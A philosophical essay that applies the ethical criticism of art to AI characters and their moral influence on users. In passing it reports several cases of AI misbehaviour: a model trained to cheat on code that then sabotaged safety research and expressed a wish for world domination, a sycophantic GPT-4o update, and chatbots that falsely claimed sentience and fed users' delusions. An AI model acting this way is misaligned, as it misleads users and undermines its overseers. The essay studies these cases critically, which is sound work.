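# Judging the Values an AI Character Teaches Its Users: Lessons from the Ethical Criticism of Art

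## AI characters, their influence on users, and the ethical criticism of art

An AI character is the stable manner, outlook and apparent values with which an AI system talks to its users. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have one, and so do companion apps, which offer a friend, partner or confidant to talk to for months. A character includes a style, which may be terse or chatty, solemn or full of jokes. It also includes moral attitudes. For example, a character may side with the user in every quarrel or ask how things look to the other person, and it may treat a broken promise as serious or trivial. Regular users encounter these attitudes repeatedly, usually without having asked for them.

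It is reasonable to ask what an AI character teaches and whether the lesson is a good one. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about novels, plays and films, an approach called ethical criticism, and psychologists have tried to measure whether stories change the people who read or watch them. An AI character has much in common with a character in a story. But unlike a fictional character, it also replies to the user and gives advice about the user's actual life, so what is true of fiction may apply only partly to AI characters.

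### How a developer makes a character

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in *The persona selection model* that a model has to simulate the people in stories and dialogues, real and invented, to predict those texts accurately. If the model is given a script in which a user asks questions and an "Assistant" answers, it will write the Assistant's lines. In a second phase, post-training, developers promote the replies they want from the Assistant and suppress the ones they do not. Anthropic compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose beliefs and wishes people can discuss although he never existed. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the Assistant "something roughly like a character" in a story that the model generates in *The Persona Selection Model*, the technical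 version of the theory. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how present assistants work, but less sure that the theory is complete or that it will still apply once post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Companies disclose little about how they shape a character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version of the process. They gave each of three small models eleven characters. One was sarcastic, one loving, one malicious behind a show of helpfulness, and one sycophantic (tending to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant). For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. The list for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

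The researchers then gave the list to a larger model, told it to behave accordingly, and had it answer a set of prompts. The small model answered the same prompts without the list. Training pushed the small model towards the larger one's answers and away from its own. The small model then produced 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers trained it further on those texts, which filled in details that the original ten statements had left open.

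Training mostly changed the models' manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the original version of one model declined in a single line. The retrained versions also declined, but one teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and another talked about rivers carving stone. Training also changed the models' values. To measure this, Maiya and colleagues gave a model pairs of traits drawn from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one trait from each pair without revealing which, and had another model judge the choice from each of 25,000 replies. Two of the characters were well-meaning, each described in ten sentences. One told hard truths for the good of humanity, and the other offered gentle support out of love for all living beings. Training made both less arrogant, but the first also became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the second became more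 contemplative and gentle. Characters with similarly kind descriptions can evidently treat a user who is in the wrong quite differently.

Large developers work from longer documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes in prose the values it wants the model to have. To produce training material, Claude itself uses the document to write conversations in which the principles might matter, write replies that fit them, and rank possible replies. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the document's length at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model.

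The other main instrument is the system prompt, a block of text that the company running a service places before every conversation. A firm that builds a companion on someone else's model can use it to supply a name, a history and an attitude without training the model. Users can also shape the character by choosing a personality in the settings, saving standing instructions, or asking the system to play a part. In *Lecture 13* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable". Researchers can also steer a model by altering its internal activity while it runs. When Maiya and colleagues, Lambert among them, prompted models to drop their assigned character, those given the character only through a system prompt dropped it easily, steering worked unevenly from model to model, and those trained to have the character mostly kept it.

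None of this gives developers full control, and training can instil values that nobody wrote down. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination. According to Anthropic, the examples had changed what sort of person the model took the Assistant to be, since someone who cheats on code may well be malicious in other ways. The wider misbehaviour stopped when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. The company compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

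Good conduct can spread in the same way. Anthropic found that training on a small set of chats in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas cut its misconduct to zero on a test where it faced a dilemma while operating software tools by itself. Training can also make a character worse by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model became what Lambert calls "absurdly sycophantic", cheering on bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had missed the change, and the company withdrew the update within days. Characters can also drift during use, so "stable" in the definition of an AI character has to mean a strong tendency. Lambert describes research in which models in therapy-like conversations gradually moved away from their usual character, until some of them reinforced delusions and encouraged isolation.

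### Why its values matter

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), of Forethought, argue in *The importance of AI character* that these choices deserve far more attention than they get. They define character as a set of stable dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations, and they attribute it to the whole system, including the system prompt and any filters, rather than to the trained model alone. They argue that AI systems will occasionally face decisions with enormous stakes, such as whether to follow an order that would help a general stage a coup. The systems will also face minor decisions, such as how to answer a user who asks how to vote, so often that a modest effect per conversation could add up to an enormous one. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an edition of the same essay with further scenarios, illustrates both points with a scene in which a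 head of state asks her AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. A sycophantic character calls the plan brave and gets to work, while another kind of character tells her that the idea has major problems.

CTV News reported at the end of July 2026 that OpenAI's models had passed one billion active users, up from 900 million a week in late February. In September the company put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. That figure may overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers have acknowledged that their method can count one person more than once, through a second account or another device. The figure also leaves out ChatGPT's rivals and most companion apps. If, for illustration, one in a thousand weekly users brought up a quarrel with a friend, 1.2 million people a week would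 be taking a private moral question to a single product.

The argument depends on users receiving the same influence, as well as on how many users there are. When a million people consult one AI character, they all get the same bias, whereas many of the biases they would get from a million different friends cancel out. But if the character doesn't change any user's views, the total effect is zero however many users it has, and a nudge too weak to alter anyone's decision may have no consequences even across a whole population. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the influence could be large, but only experiments on users can establish the size of the effect on each one.

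*Judging the Values an AI Character Teaches Its Users* takes very seriously the objection that competition may leave developers with little real choice of character, and that users' own instructions may override whatever choice remains. If people prefer flattery, the company that supplies it will win, and a user determined to do something wrong will ignore the AI's protests or tell it to behave differently. The objection has some support. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within about 24 hours.

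MacAskill and Davidson reply that the constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably, yet all survive in the same market. People often come to an AI without a settled view of what they want, so several different answers would satisfy them. Some improvements have almost no commercial downside. For example, an invitation to reflect on their values may annoy users slightly, but not enough to make them switch. Early choices also shape later demand, because the public is still forming its expectations of AI, and the characters people talk to will influence their ethical views and their ideas about how to reflect. They add that governments will eventually make demands about how powerful AI behaves, and that it would be better to work these out in advance than in a crisis.

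The commercial pressure on AI companions is probably stronger than these replies suggest. Someone complaining about a friend often wants agreement and can find another app that provides it. But they may still be undecided about who was right, which leaves a character room to influence their opinion.

### Ethical criticism and three separate questions

Ethical criticism means judging a work of art morally and asking whether that judgement affects its worth as art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* describes two old extremes. Tolstoy valued art for the purpose it serves in human life, so he considered its moral significance central to its worth. Oscar Wilde thought moral considerations were irrelevant to how good a work is. Few philosophers now defend either view. Most accept that a novel or film can have moral faults, but they disagree about whether those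 faults make it worse as art. The debate has focused on narrative, because readers usually need some moral understanding to make sense of stories about human affairs. That focus suits AI characters, because users tell them stories about their own lives.

In an invented example, a man borrows rent money from a friend and does not pay it back. The friend asks for it repeatedly and becomes less polite. Over several months, the man mentions this to his AI companion, a warm character that remembers his troubles and tells him each time, "Your friend is being petty." A second user asks an AI system for a role-play about a swindler. The swindler, who is the villain, is trying to manipulate a young clerk who owes a friend money, and he tells the clerk, "Your friend is being petty." Although the words are identical, most people would hesitate to judge the two cases alike.

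A critic can judge whether either character is morally flawed by examining its attitude towards the debt and the friend, without knowing whether anyone repays the money. The companion offers its remark as sincere advice about a real person with a fair claim. The swindler's remark is part of a scene that the user requested, and it is not obvious that the scene, or the system that produced it, endorses his view of people who want their money back.

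Judging whether a character has a moral flaw is different from judging whether the flaw makes it a worse character of its kind. A swindler who gave the clerk the good advice to settle his debts promptly would be a poor swindler. The companion is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a good companion is just pleasant company or something closer to a good friend, who would presumably mention the loan. Philosophers of art disagree about a parallel question for novels. Autonomists hold that moral value never affects artistic value, while ethicists hold that a morally bad attitude in a work always counts against it artistically to some extent.

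Another question is whether the character changes its users, and nobody can settle it by reading the transcripts more closely. The man may repay his friend next week despite everything the companion has told him, or he may come to feel that people who ask for their money back are generally small-minded.

Defenders of ethical criticism have good reason to separate moral judgments of a work from claims about its effects on people. The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that bad attitudes count against a work, but he denies that this commits him to the thesis that good art improves people or that bad art corrupts them. The distinction matters because opponents such as the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner object that there is no evidence that literature makes anyone better. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this objection assumes that a work's moral value consists in its effects.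 A consequentialist about art, who accepts that assumption, has to establish or at least estimate those effects before judging the work morally. Everyone else can call the companion's attitude to the loan bad even if the man ignores it, and can also admit that a character with excellent values might not change its users at all.

Researchers who study such changes usually report an effect size, often written d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If users of the companion rated the duty to repay a friend at 66 out of 100 on average, users of a neutral character rated it at 70, and the standard deviation in each group was 20, d would be 4/20, or 0.2. This would be weak evidence that the companion changed users' views if they had picked their own characters, since someone who has already decided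 not to repay a friend may well seek out a companion that agrees with him. Randomly assigning people to the characters removes that problem.

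## What exactly is being judged when an AI character is judged

Someone who objects to the companion's remark, "Your friend is being petty," may be judging any of five things. The narrowest is the reply itself. The second is the conversation around it, in which the man may have mentioned that his friend demanded the money at a funeral. The third is the character, meaning the companion's tendency to side with its users across many conversations. The fourth is the system that produces the character, made up of a trained model, a system prompt, filters, a memory and an app. The fifth is the company that decided to build and sell that system.

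Verdicts on a reply, a conversation, a character and a system can differ. A companion that calls everybody's friends petty will sometimes be right, so an unfair character can give a fair reply. A decent character can also produce an ugly conversation when a user has spent three weeks coaching it to take his side. The kind of judgement also changes with the target. A reply, a conversation or a character can show a bad attitude towards a friend who has a fair claim. A system can be badly designed, but only people can be blamed, including the company's staff and sometimes the user.

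Philosophers have recently tried to work out what a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though it runs on computers around the world. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, treat characters as real patterns that arise in conversation and can persist across several copies of a model.

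Chalmers's entity is too small a unit for judging values, because the man talks to one thread of conversation and the next user meets the same attitude in another. The model is too big, because it may also be playing the swindler for somebody else. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's boundary can be drawn coherently in several ways, including around the instance, the model or the persona. A critic of values has good reason to draw it around the character, provided the character is stable enough to have a boundary.

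### Make-believe and its props

The idea that chatbots are a kind of fiction draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, set out in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Walton starts from children's games. Suppose two children playing doctor agree that a cup is a stethoscope. The cup is now a prop, an object that determines, under the rules of the game, what the players should imagine. If one child holds the cup to the other's chest, it is fictional that a doctor is listening to a heart, and a child who insists that it is only a cup has stopped playing. "Fictional" here means "to be imagined" and, as *Scientific counterfactuals as make-believe* points out, implies nothing about whether the thing imagined is accurate.

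Walton treats novels as props too. Readers of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* are supposed to imagine that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader who denies it has misread the book. Readers can pity Myshkin without believing that he exists. Walton calls such feelings quasi-emotions because they arise from imagining rather than belief. A prop doesn't need a maker who intended it as one. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, and if cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could still read and enjoy it. Because a story needs no author on this view, the theory can also cover chatbots, whose sentences no person composed.

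Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) uses the theory to solve a puzzle about language. On the main philosophical accounts, words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate something, follows a convention, or has the right causal connection to the things the words name. Mallory argues that the chatbots of the time met none of these conditions, so their output was literally meaningless. Yet people converse with chatbots and learn from them. Either these people are all deluded or they are imagining that somebody is speaking to them, and Mallory thinks the second is more plausible.

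The test case is ELIZA, an early program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write it, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He thought she was deluded. Mallory replies that if she had believed the program was intelligent, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more like a theatregoer who cries at a death on stage and would prefer her colleagues not to watch. On this account, the text on the screen is the prop, and the therapist is a character who exists only in the game. The character is also distinct from the software, since Siri has remained the same character while Apple has replaced the program underneath.

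People can use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot can find the town by imagining a boot. Likewise, a person who asks Siri when a film starts imagines that somebody has answered, but learns the real start time. This part of Mallory's account matters most for moral influence, because users can come to believe an AI character's verdict on a real friend in the same way. The film time is reliable because it comes from a listings database, and anyone can check it at the cinema. A verdict such as "Your friend is being petty" has no comparable source or check.

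*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects Mallory's premise that the output is meaningless. Mallory limited the theory to chatbots that existed in 2023 and allowed that later systems might have intentions. Ethical critics can stay neutral on this because, whether the companion literally insults the friend or only does so in make-believe, the man comes away with the same opinion of him.

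Later fictionalists focus on what is unusual about these fictions. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, the philosopher Tom Roberts (2026) finds that they are interactive, have no author in the traditional sense, involve the user as a participant, and mix the real world with an imaginary one. Roberts thinks make-believe explains why people feel little guilt about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off. The protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o are weak evidence for or against this, because viewers can be distraught when a television series ends without thinking that anyone has wronged its characters.

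### Novels, video games and chatbots

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues build on Walton and Mallory and ask who is responsible when a conversation with a chatbot leads to harm. They quote users who describe their attitude in fictionalist terms. One woman compared her chatbot boyfriend to a romance novel, which people read although they know it isn't true. Another user, who had built a chatbot to imitate someone who had died, "wanted to pretend it was really him". These interviews illustrate the attitude well but do not show how common it is. The researchers then compare three media on four dimensions.

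| | Novel | Video game | AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creators' control** | Complete over the text, almost none over readers after publication | Developers set the rules and can update them; players choose within them and sometimes get round them | Companies set the starting personality and limits, and can change both after release; users shape much of the rest |
| **Fictional world** | Fixed, and the same for every reader | Partly fixed, partly dependent on the player | Changes with each exchange and adapts to one user |
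| **Type of engagement** | Passive: readers interpret a finished text | Active, within the game's rules | Active: users help to write the fiction |
| **Structure of the experience** | Episodic, with natural stopping points | Mixed, usually with clear ways in and out | Continuous, available at any hour and during other activities |

"Passive" understates what readers do, since they have to judge the people in a story to follow it. But the other contrasts are sound, and two of them make a chatbot harder to criticise than a book. A novel ends, which gives its readers a chance to ask what they think of it, while conversations with the companion have no set end. Everyone who reads *The Idiot* also reads roughly the same text and can argue about it with other readers. Nobody else has read the man's conversations about his friend, so if the companion has been unfair, no one else can point it out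 to him.

### What a company can foresee and control

The comparison might seem to let AI companies off. A novelist chooses every word of a book, while a company cannot know what its chatbot will write tomorrow. Voinea and colleagues argue that companies are nonetheless more responsible than novelists, in four steps:

1. Anyone who makes something has a moral duty, other things being equal, to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm.
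2. AI companies can foresee general kinds of harm, because they can monitor conversations and because some risks are obvious from the design.
3. They can reduce those harms, because they keep control of the product after release.
4. So they are morally responsible if they fail to take reasonable steps, even when nobody at the company intended the harm or could have predicted the particular reply.

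A chatbot company can change every copy of its product overnight, whereas Goethe could not alter the copies of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* already sold, even after reports of suicides among young men. Voinea and colleagues add that companies build "leaky" fiction, which weakens the user's sense that it is fiction. A companion that writes "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" draws on the ordinary rules of friendship, as does an app that looks like the one people use to text their friends. If the risk of harm remains grave after serious efforts to reduce it, the company may have a duty to withdraw the product.

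The premise about control is well supported. When Replika, a companion app, was found to be sexually harassing users, its developer cut back the app's capacity for erotic role-play. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025) reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to it. Users complained that it now sounded like a robot, and the company changed it back. These changes show that the company could control the character. They also show that customers can make the safer setting expensive for the company, but that expense does not remove its duty of care.

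Companies have less control in some parts of the industry. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run the model on their own machines. The company can then neither watch the conversations nor recall the model, so its position is much like Goethe's. When a small firm builds a companion on a large developer's model, each can foresee and prevent different things, so responsibility should be divided between them.

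The premise about monitoring holds for only some harms. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the company studies how people interact with Claude at scale and uses the findings to change Claude's behaviour, as the argument requires. Voinea and colleagues concede that automated monitoring struggles with sarcasm, idiom and context. It can probably catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But it would be much harder to notice that a man has been growing less willing to pay his debts, because each of the companion's remarks seems ordinary and the unpaid rent money never appears in the logs.

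A company that wanted to prevent such harm might also not know what to change. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, examined 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots. They found little empirical work connecting the effects of human-like features to concrete design guidance. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis in which such features had only a small positive effect on how socially people responded, and the effect varied with the setting.

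The argument therefore succeeds for companies that run their own chatbots, when the harm is recognisable. Sycophancy is now such a harm, since OpenAI has had to withdraw an update because of it. The argument is less conclusive about gradual changes in a user's values. Voinea and colleagues set aside long-term effects on imagination and self-conception, and whether a prudent company should foresee these effects depends on whether they occur.

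Responsibility for harm is also separate from the moral quality of the character. A company may have taken every reasonable step and still have produced a character that is contemptuous of creditors. The company's duty of care does not depend on chatbots being fiction, because a ladder manufacturer has the same duty. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, holds that AI agents are accountable only within a fiction, and that developers should make the fiction clear to users. That demand is reasonable, but meeting it would settle little. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that fictionalism gives some insight into users' relationships with chatbots but does not resolve the ethical worries about dependency and exploitation.

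### Users who are not pretending

Many users do not seem to be playing a game. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides the starkest evidence. It analyses the conversations of people whose beliefs had spiralled while they talked to chatbots. Every participant took the chatbot to be sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest. In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines the case of one such user, who trusted a character that ChatGPT had assembled from familiar science-fiction plots.

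These users are not typical, since the researchers studied people who had come to harm. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded and denies only that delusion is the norm. But ordinary users do not fit neatly into either group. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, an interview study of people with AI companions, places their attitudes somewhere between belief and make-believe. One participant's ironic description of his companion suggested that he did not mean everything he said about it. *Speaking to no one* argues that this middle position is unstable, because a chatbot's language constantly implies a listener who understands when there is none.

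*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes several attitudes, from strategic pretence to full belief. In between is "imaginative affirmation", in which a user accepts in imagination that the chatbot has feelings, perhaps to enjoy the conversation more, while possibly believing the opposite. This differs from belief because the user does not rely on the idea when deciding what to do or making plans.

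That test is useful here because the man in the example could believe both that somebody is there who cares about him and that his friend is petty. He may only imagine the first and yet act on the second by ignoring the friend's messages. Fictionalism about chatbots is a theory of the first opinion and could be entirely correct about him, but his moral views would change through the second. So whether most users think they are talking to someone does not matter much for judging the companion's values.

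People who ask ChatGPT whether they were rude to a sister-in-law want an answer about their actual sister-in-law. Novels also include real things, such as Paris in *A Tale of Two Cities*, but Dickens does not advise readers about their own lives. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) goes further and argues that talking to a chatbot is a real conversation, not a simulated one. An actor who plays a doctor pretends to treat a patient, but a language model is not an individual that has decided to pretend to converse.

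That argument is relevant to disclaimers even if critics don't accept all of it. Character.AI, a service that offers thousands of characters, warns users that "everything Characters say is made up". On Walton's own theory, whether something is a prop depends on how people use it. The swindler's remark is part of a story, but if the man asks for advice about a real debt and takes the reply as advice, the disclaimer does not make that reply part of a story too.

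### Who writes the character

It is usually easy to say whose attitude a novel expresses, or at least who wrote it. Chatbots have no such person. Voinea and colleagues discuss Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and specified that he should be dominant and possessive but sweet. She also told him about her sexual fantasies. During their conversations, Leo said he had two other lovers, a detail that neither Ayrin nor anyone at OpenAI had written.

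An AI character can still have authors. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's researchers work to "develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was taking a job helping to design Claude's character and constitution. These people write something closer to what Weizenbaum gave ELIZA, which he compared to the rules an actor follows when improvising around a theme, than to Claude's actual replies, which they do not write.

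Users and companies therefore share authorship of an AI character. Users write much of a particular conversation, and some also write the role. The company, along with any firm that adds its own system prompt, writes the tendencies that the character brings to conversations with everyone. If Ayrin asks for a possessive boyfriend and gets one, she is largely the author of his possessiveness. But the company is the author of the flattery when an assistant that no one has customised flatters a million people, even if the flattery was an accident of training. A critic can describe an attitude before deciding whose it is. Similarly, the critic Wayne Booth attributed the values a reader infers from a novel to an implied author, whose values may differ from the novelist's own.

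### Whether anything is stable enough to criticise

All this assumes that a character has lasting tendencies. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such tendencies are. They asked models for their positions, gave them a task that filled their context (the text a model uses when it replies), and then asked again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to comply with a risky request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade it by supplying information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases.

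Grok 4 also changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after just reading long texts. The changes were smaller when models did their own research on the web, and only 1.7% for GPT-5. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which a choice of action implied a position, such as whether to order plastic cutlery. After a debate, GPT-5 and Claude each changed about 40% of these choices. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

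The figures probably exaggerate how much models change their positions with ordinary users. The researchers chose questions on which models from different companies often disagree, so many of the positions were contestable. A forced choice between two answers also makes a slight change of mind look like a reversal. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved by an average of 29 points after a debate and Claude by 19. The models are from 2025, and their opponent was another model arguing a case, which is rather different from a user complaining about a friend. Some of the changes may also have been improvements, since a good adviser changes position in response to a good argument.

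Even if the results are taken at face value, there is still a character to criticise, because two models gave way to very different extents under the same pressure, which is itself a difference in character. Suppose that a companion calls the user's friend petty in January and, after weeks of the user's complaints, calls him a parasite in March. Its opinion of the friend has drifted, but it was ready to adopt the user's opinion all along, and a critic should object to that readiness. Some traits even withstand direct instructions to drop them, as the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained into small models mostly did.

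A character may also be stable only in certain settings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which developers use to give a model the values they want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey heads a team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, so he is well placed to know. If he is right, a model that is frank with users about their quarrels may not be frank when it drafts their emails.

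Other Anthropic research suggests that the training method matters. Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its score on the test but not its conduct in separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably improved its conduct more widely. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, then on identical examples of good conduct. The models could learn different values depending on which specification the documents discussed. Broad traits are therefore possible, but a critic cannot assume that any particular trait is broad.

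A critic of an AI character is best understood as judging a pattern across many conversations, and should name the kind of conversation. To test whether the companion is fair to absent friends, a critic could give it a hundred quarrels, with the user plainly at fault in half of them. If it sided with the user in 46 of the 50 cases where he was right and 43 of the 50 where he was wrong, who was at fault would have made little difference to its answers, and no single transcript could show this. The critic could repeat the test after a long, friendly conversation to see whether the bias grows. The verdict would apply only to how the companion advises on quarrels.

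One objection is that no user experiences the whole pattern. The man has only his own conversations, and if the companion has been cruel to him, he will not care that it is kind on average. This is a good reason to judge single conversations too, and to look for rare failures instead of reporting only an average. A character that is gentle with 99 users and vicious to the hundredth, who happens to be the loneliest, has a serious flaw. But we still need the pattern to tell whether the man was unlucky or whether the companion treats everyone in his position this way, and the pattern is what the company can change.

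A more practical difficulty is that most conversations are private, so outside critics usually have to invent their own. An invented user may not sulk or keep complaining for months the way a real one does. The company has the real conversations, but it also has a stake in the verdict. Critics who rely on invented conversations should publish them, including the replies, so that others can check whether the conversations are realistic and the sample is fair.

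## Showing a wrong, endorsing it, and inviting the user to share it

Testing the companion on a hundred quarrels can show that it sides with its users too often. A critic also needs to know where a moral flaw can lie in order to explain what is wrong with the companion's remarks and decide whether the swindler's identical remark is wrong too.

Suppose a war film shows soldiers burning down a village. People who call the film immoral might be objecting to any of five things. The first is what the film depicts, the burning itself. The second is its manifested attitude, the stance it takes towards the burning, which it could present as a crime, a sad necessity or a splendid sight. The third is its prescribed response, the reaction it invites, such as cheering for the soldiers. The fourth is how the crew made the film, perhaps by putting extras in real danger. The fifth is the film's effects,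 such as making some viewers care less about civilians.

Depicting a wrong is rarely a flaw in itself. Van Gerwen, in *Ethical Autonomism*, rejects what he calls radical moralism, the view that a work showing wicked acts is itself wicked. If that were right, newspapers would be wicked whenever they reported a murder. A radical moralist could reply that newspapers have a duty to tell the truth and art does not. Van Gerwen answers that art's task is to give people an absorbing experience, so a critic has to look at how a work shows its events. For example, one film can make viewers feel what a punch in the face does to a person, while another makes the same punch look easy to throw and painless to receive.

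Devereaux (2004), in *Moral Judgments and Works of Art*, gives a subtler example, Bernhard Schlink's novel *The Reader*. Its central figure, Hannah, was a concentration-camp guard who did nothing when a church full of women prisoners burned. Devereaux objects that the novel uses Hannah's illiteracy, and her shame about it, partly to excuse her crimes. She does not mind that the novel contains such a woman, or that its narrator is complacent about her, since a novelist might invent a complacent narrator to expose complacency. Other readers may disagree that the novel excuses Hannah, but they would have to argue from the whole novel. Devereaux notes that nobody can settle such a question by counting a book's offensive words. A word filter on a chatbot has the same weakness, because it would stop a swindler who uses slurs and let through a companion that is politely unfair to a friend.

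A critic also cannot rely on the attitude a work professes. The lecture notes *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art* give Gaut's example of a novel that claims to condemn the sexual activities it describes but dwells on them in a prying way, and so manifests titillation. A companion could similarly say it isn't taking sides and then spend ten messages on the friend's faults.

A book can't hold attitudes itself, but according to Devereaux, people read a story as if someone had organised it to raise certain questions. She calls this imagined organiser the posited author, and treats moral judgements of a novel as judgements of that figure. The posited author is neither the narrator nor the person who wrote the book. It also differs from Booth's implied author, which on her reading of Booth is partly a self that the writer creates. Because readers construct the posited author, the idea could be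 extended to chatbot text that nobody composed. But readers can find a purpose in an accident, so a critic should check whether an attitude recurs before attributing it to an AI character.

A work's attitude is closely connected to the response it invites. Gaut holds that a work manifests an attitude by prescribing responses to the events it describes, but the attitude and the response can differ for a time. A novel might get its readers to like a charming murderer for 200 pages and then show them what they had overlooked. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Art, Emotion and Ethics* reports that Gaut calls this the seduction strategy, and it complains that Gaut finds the strategy in too many suspect works. With an AI character, the critic also has to consider the user's trust in the character. The companion shows contempt for the friend and invites the man both to share that contempt and to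 trust the companion.

### Titian's *Rape of Europa*

Titian painted the *Rape of Europa* between 1560 and 1562 for Philip II of Spain. In the myth, Jupiter disguises himself as a bull, carries Europa out to sea and rapes her on Crete. The painting shows her on the bull's back, clinging to a horn with one hand and waving a length of red silk with the other. The philosopher Anne Eaton argues in *Where Ethics and Aesthetics Meet* (2003) that the painting eroticises rape, and in her dissertation, *Titian's "Rape of Europa"* (2003), that it also celebrates rape. She objects to how Titian treats the subject, since a painter could show the same abduction as simply terrifying.

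Ravasio's *What is the Connection Between Art and Morality?* sets out Eaton's evidence. The painting's colours are joyous and its mood is serene. Interpreters often see ecstasy in Europa's face rather than pain or fear, and the composition draws the eye to her body in a sexual way. Yet the painting also clearly shows that Jupiter is taking her by force. Eaton concludes that it expresses the view that women may enjoy sexual abuse even while they resist it.

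The Gardner Museum, which owns the painting, describes it differently. *The Rape of Europa*, one of the museum's texts, describes Europa as bewildered and waving the silk to raise the alarm, while her companions on the shore signal back in distress. A second text, *Rape of Europa*, stresses her helplessness and the pathos of her position, though it also calls the ordeal a "terrifying but transformative experience" that may end well. Europa's alarm is consistent with Eaton's reading, in which the painting presents the abduction as both unwanted and enjoyable. But a viewer who finds more terror than ecstasy in the painting has some reason to judge its attitude less harshly. Since both sides agree that the painting depicts a rape, their disagreement must be about its attitude toward the rape.

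The painting's ethical flaw is also separate from the artist's conduct and the painting's effects on viewers. Titian could paint the scene without assaulting anyone. Eaton could be right about the painting even if it has never made a viewer more tolerant of rape, and a sober painting of the same abduction might still excite somebody. Eaton also thinks the ethical flaw makes the painting worse as art, but that requires a further argument about whether the responses a work prescribes are merited.

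### Attitudes towards people who do not exist

Europa is a mythical figure, and the swindler, the clerk and the clerk's creditor exist only in a role-play. If nobody exists to be wronged, it is not obvious how an attitude towards these characters could be wrong.

Gaut replies with an example that Patridge (2008), in *Monstrous Thoughts and the Moral Identity Thesis*, examines in detail. A man's sexual life consists entirely of fantasies about raping imaginary women. He may be in prison for life, so he will never act on the fantasies, and they insult no actual woman. Gaut still thinks the fantasies count against him morally, because his pleasure in them is real and shows an attitude he actually has.

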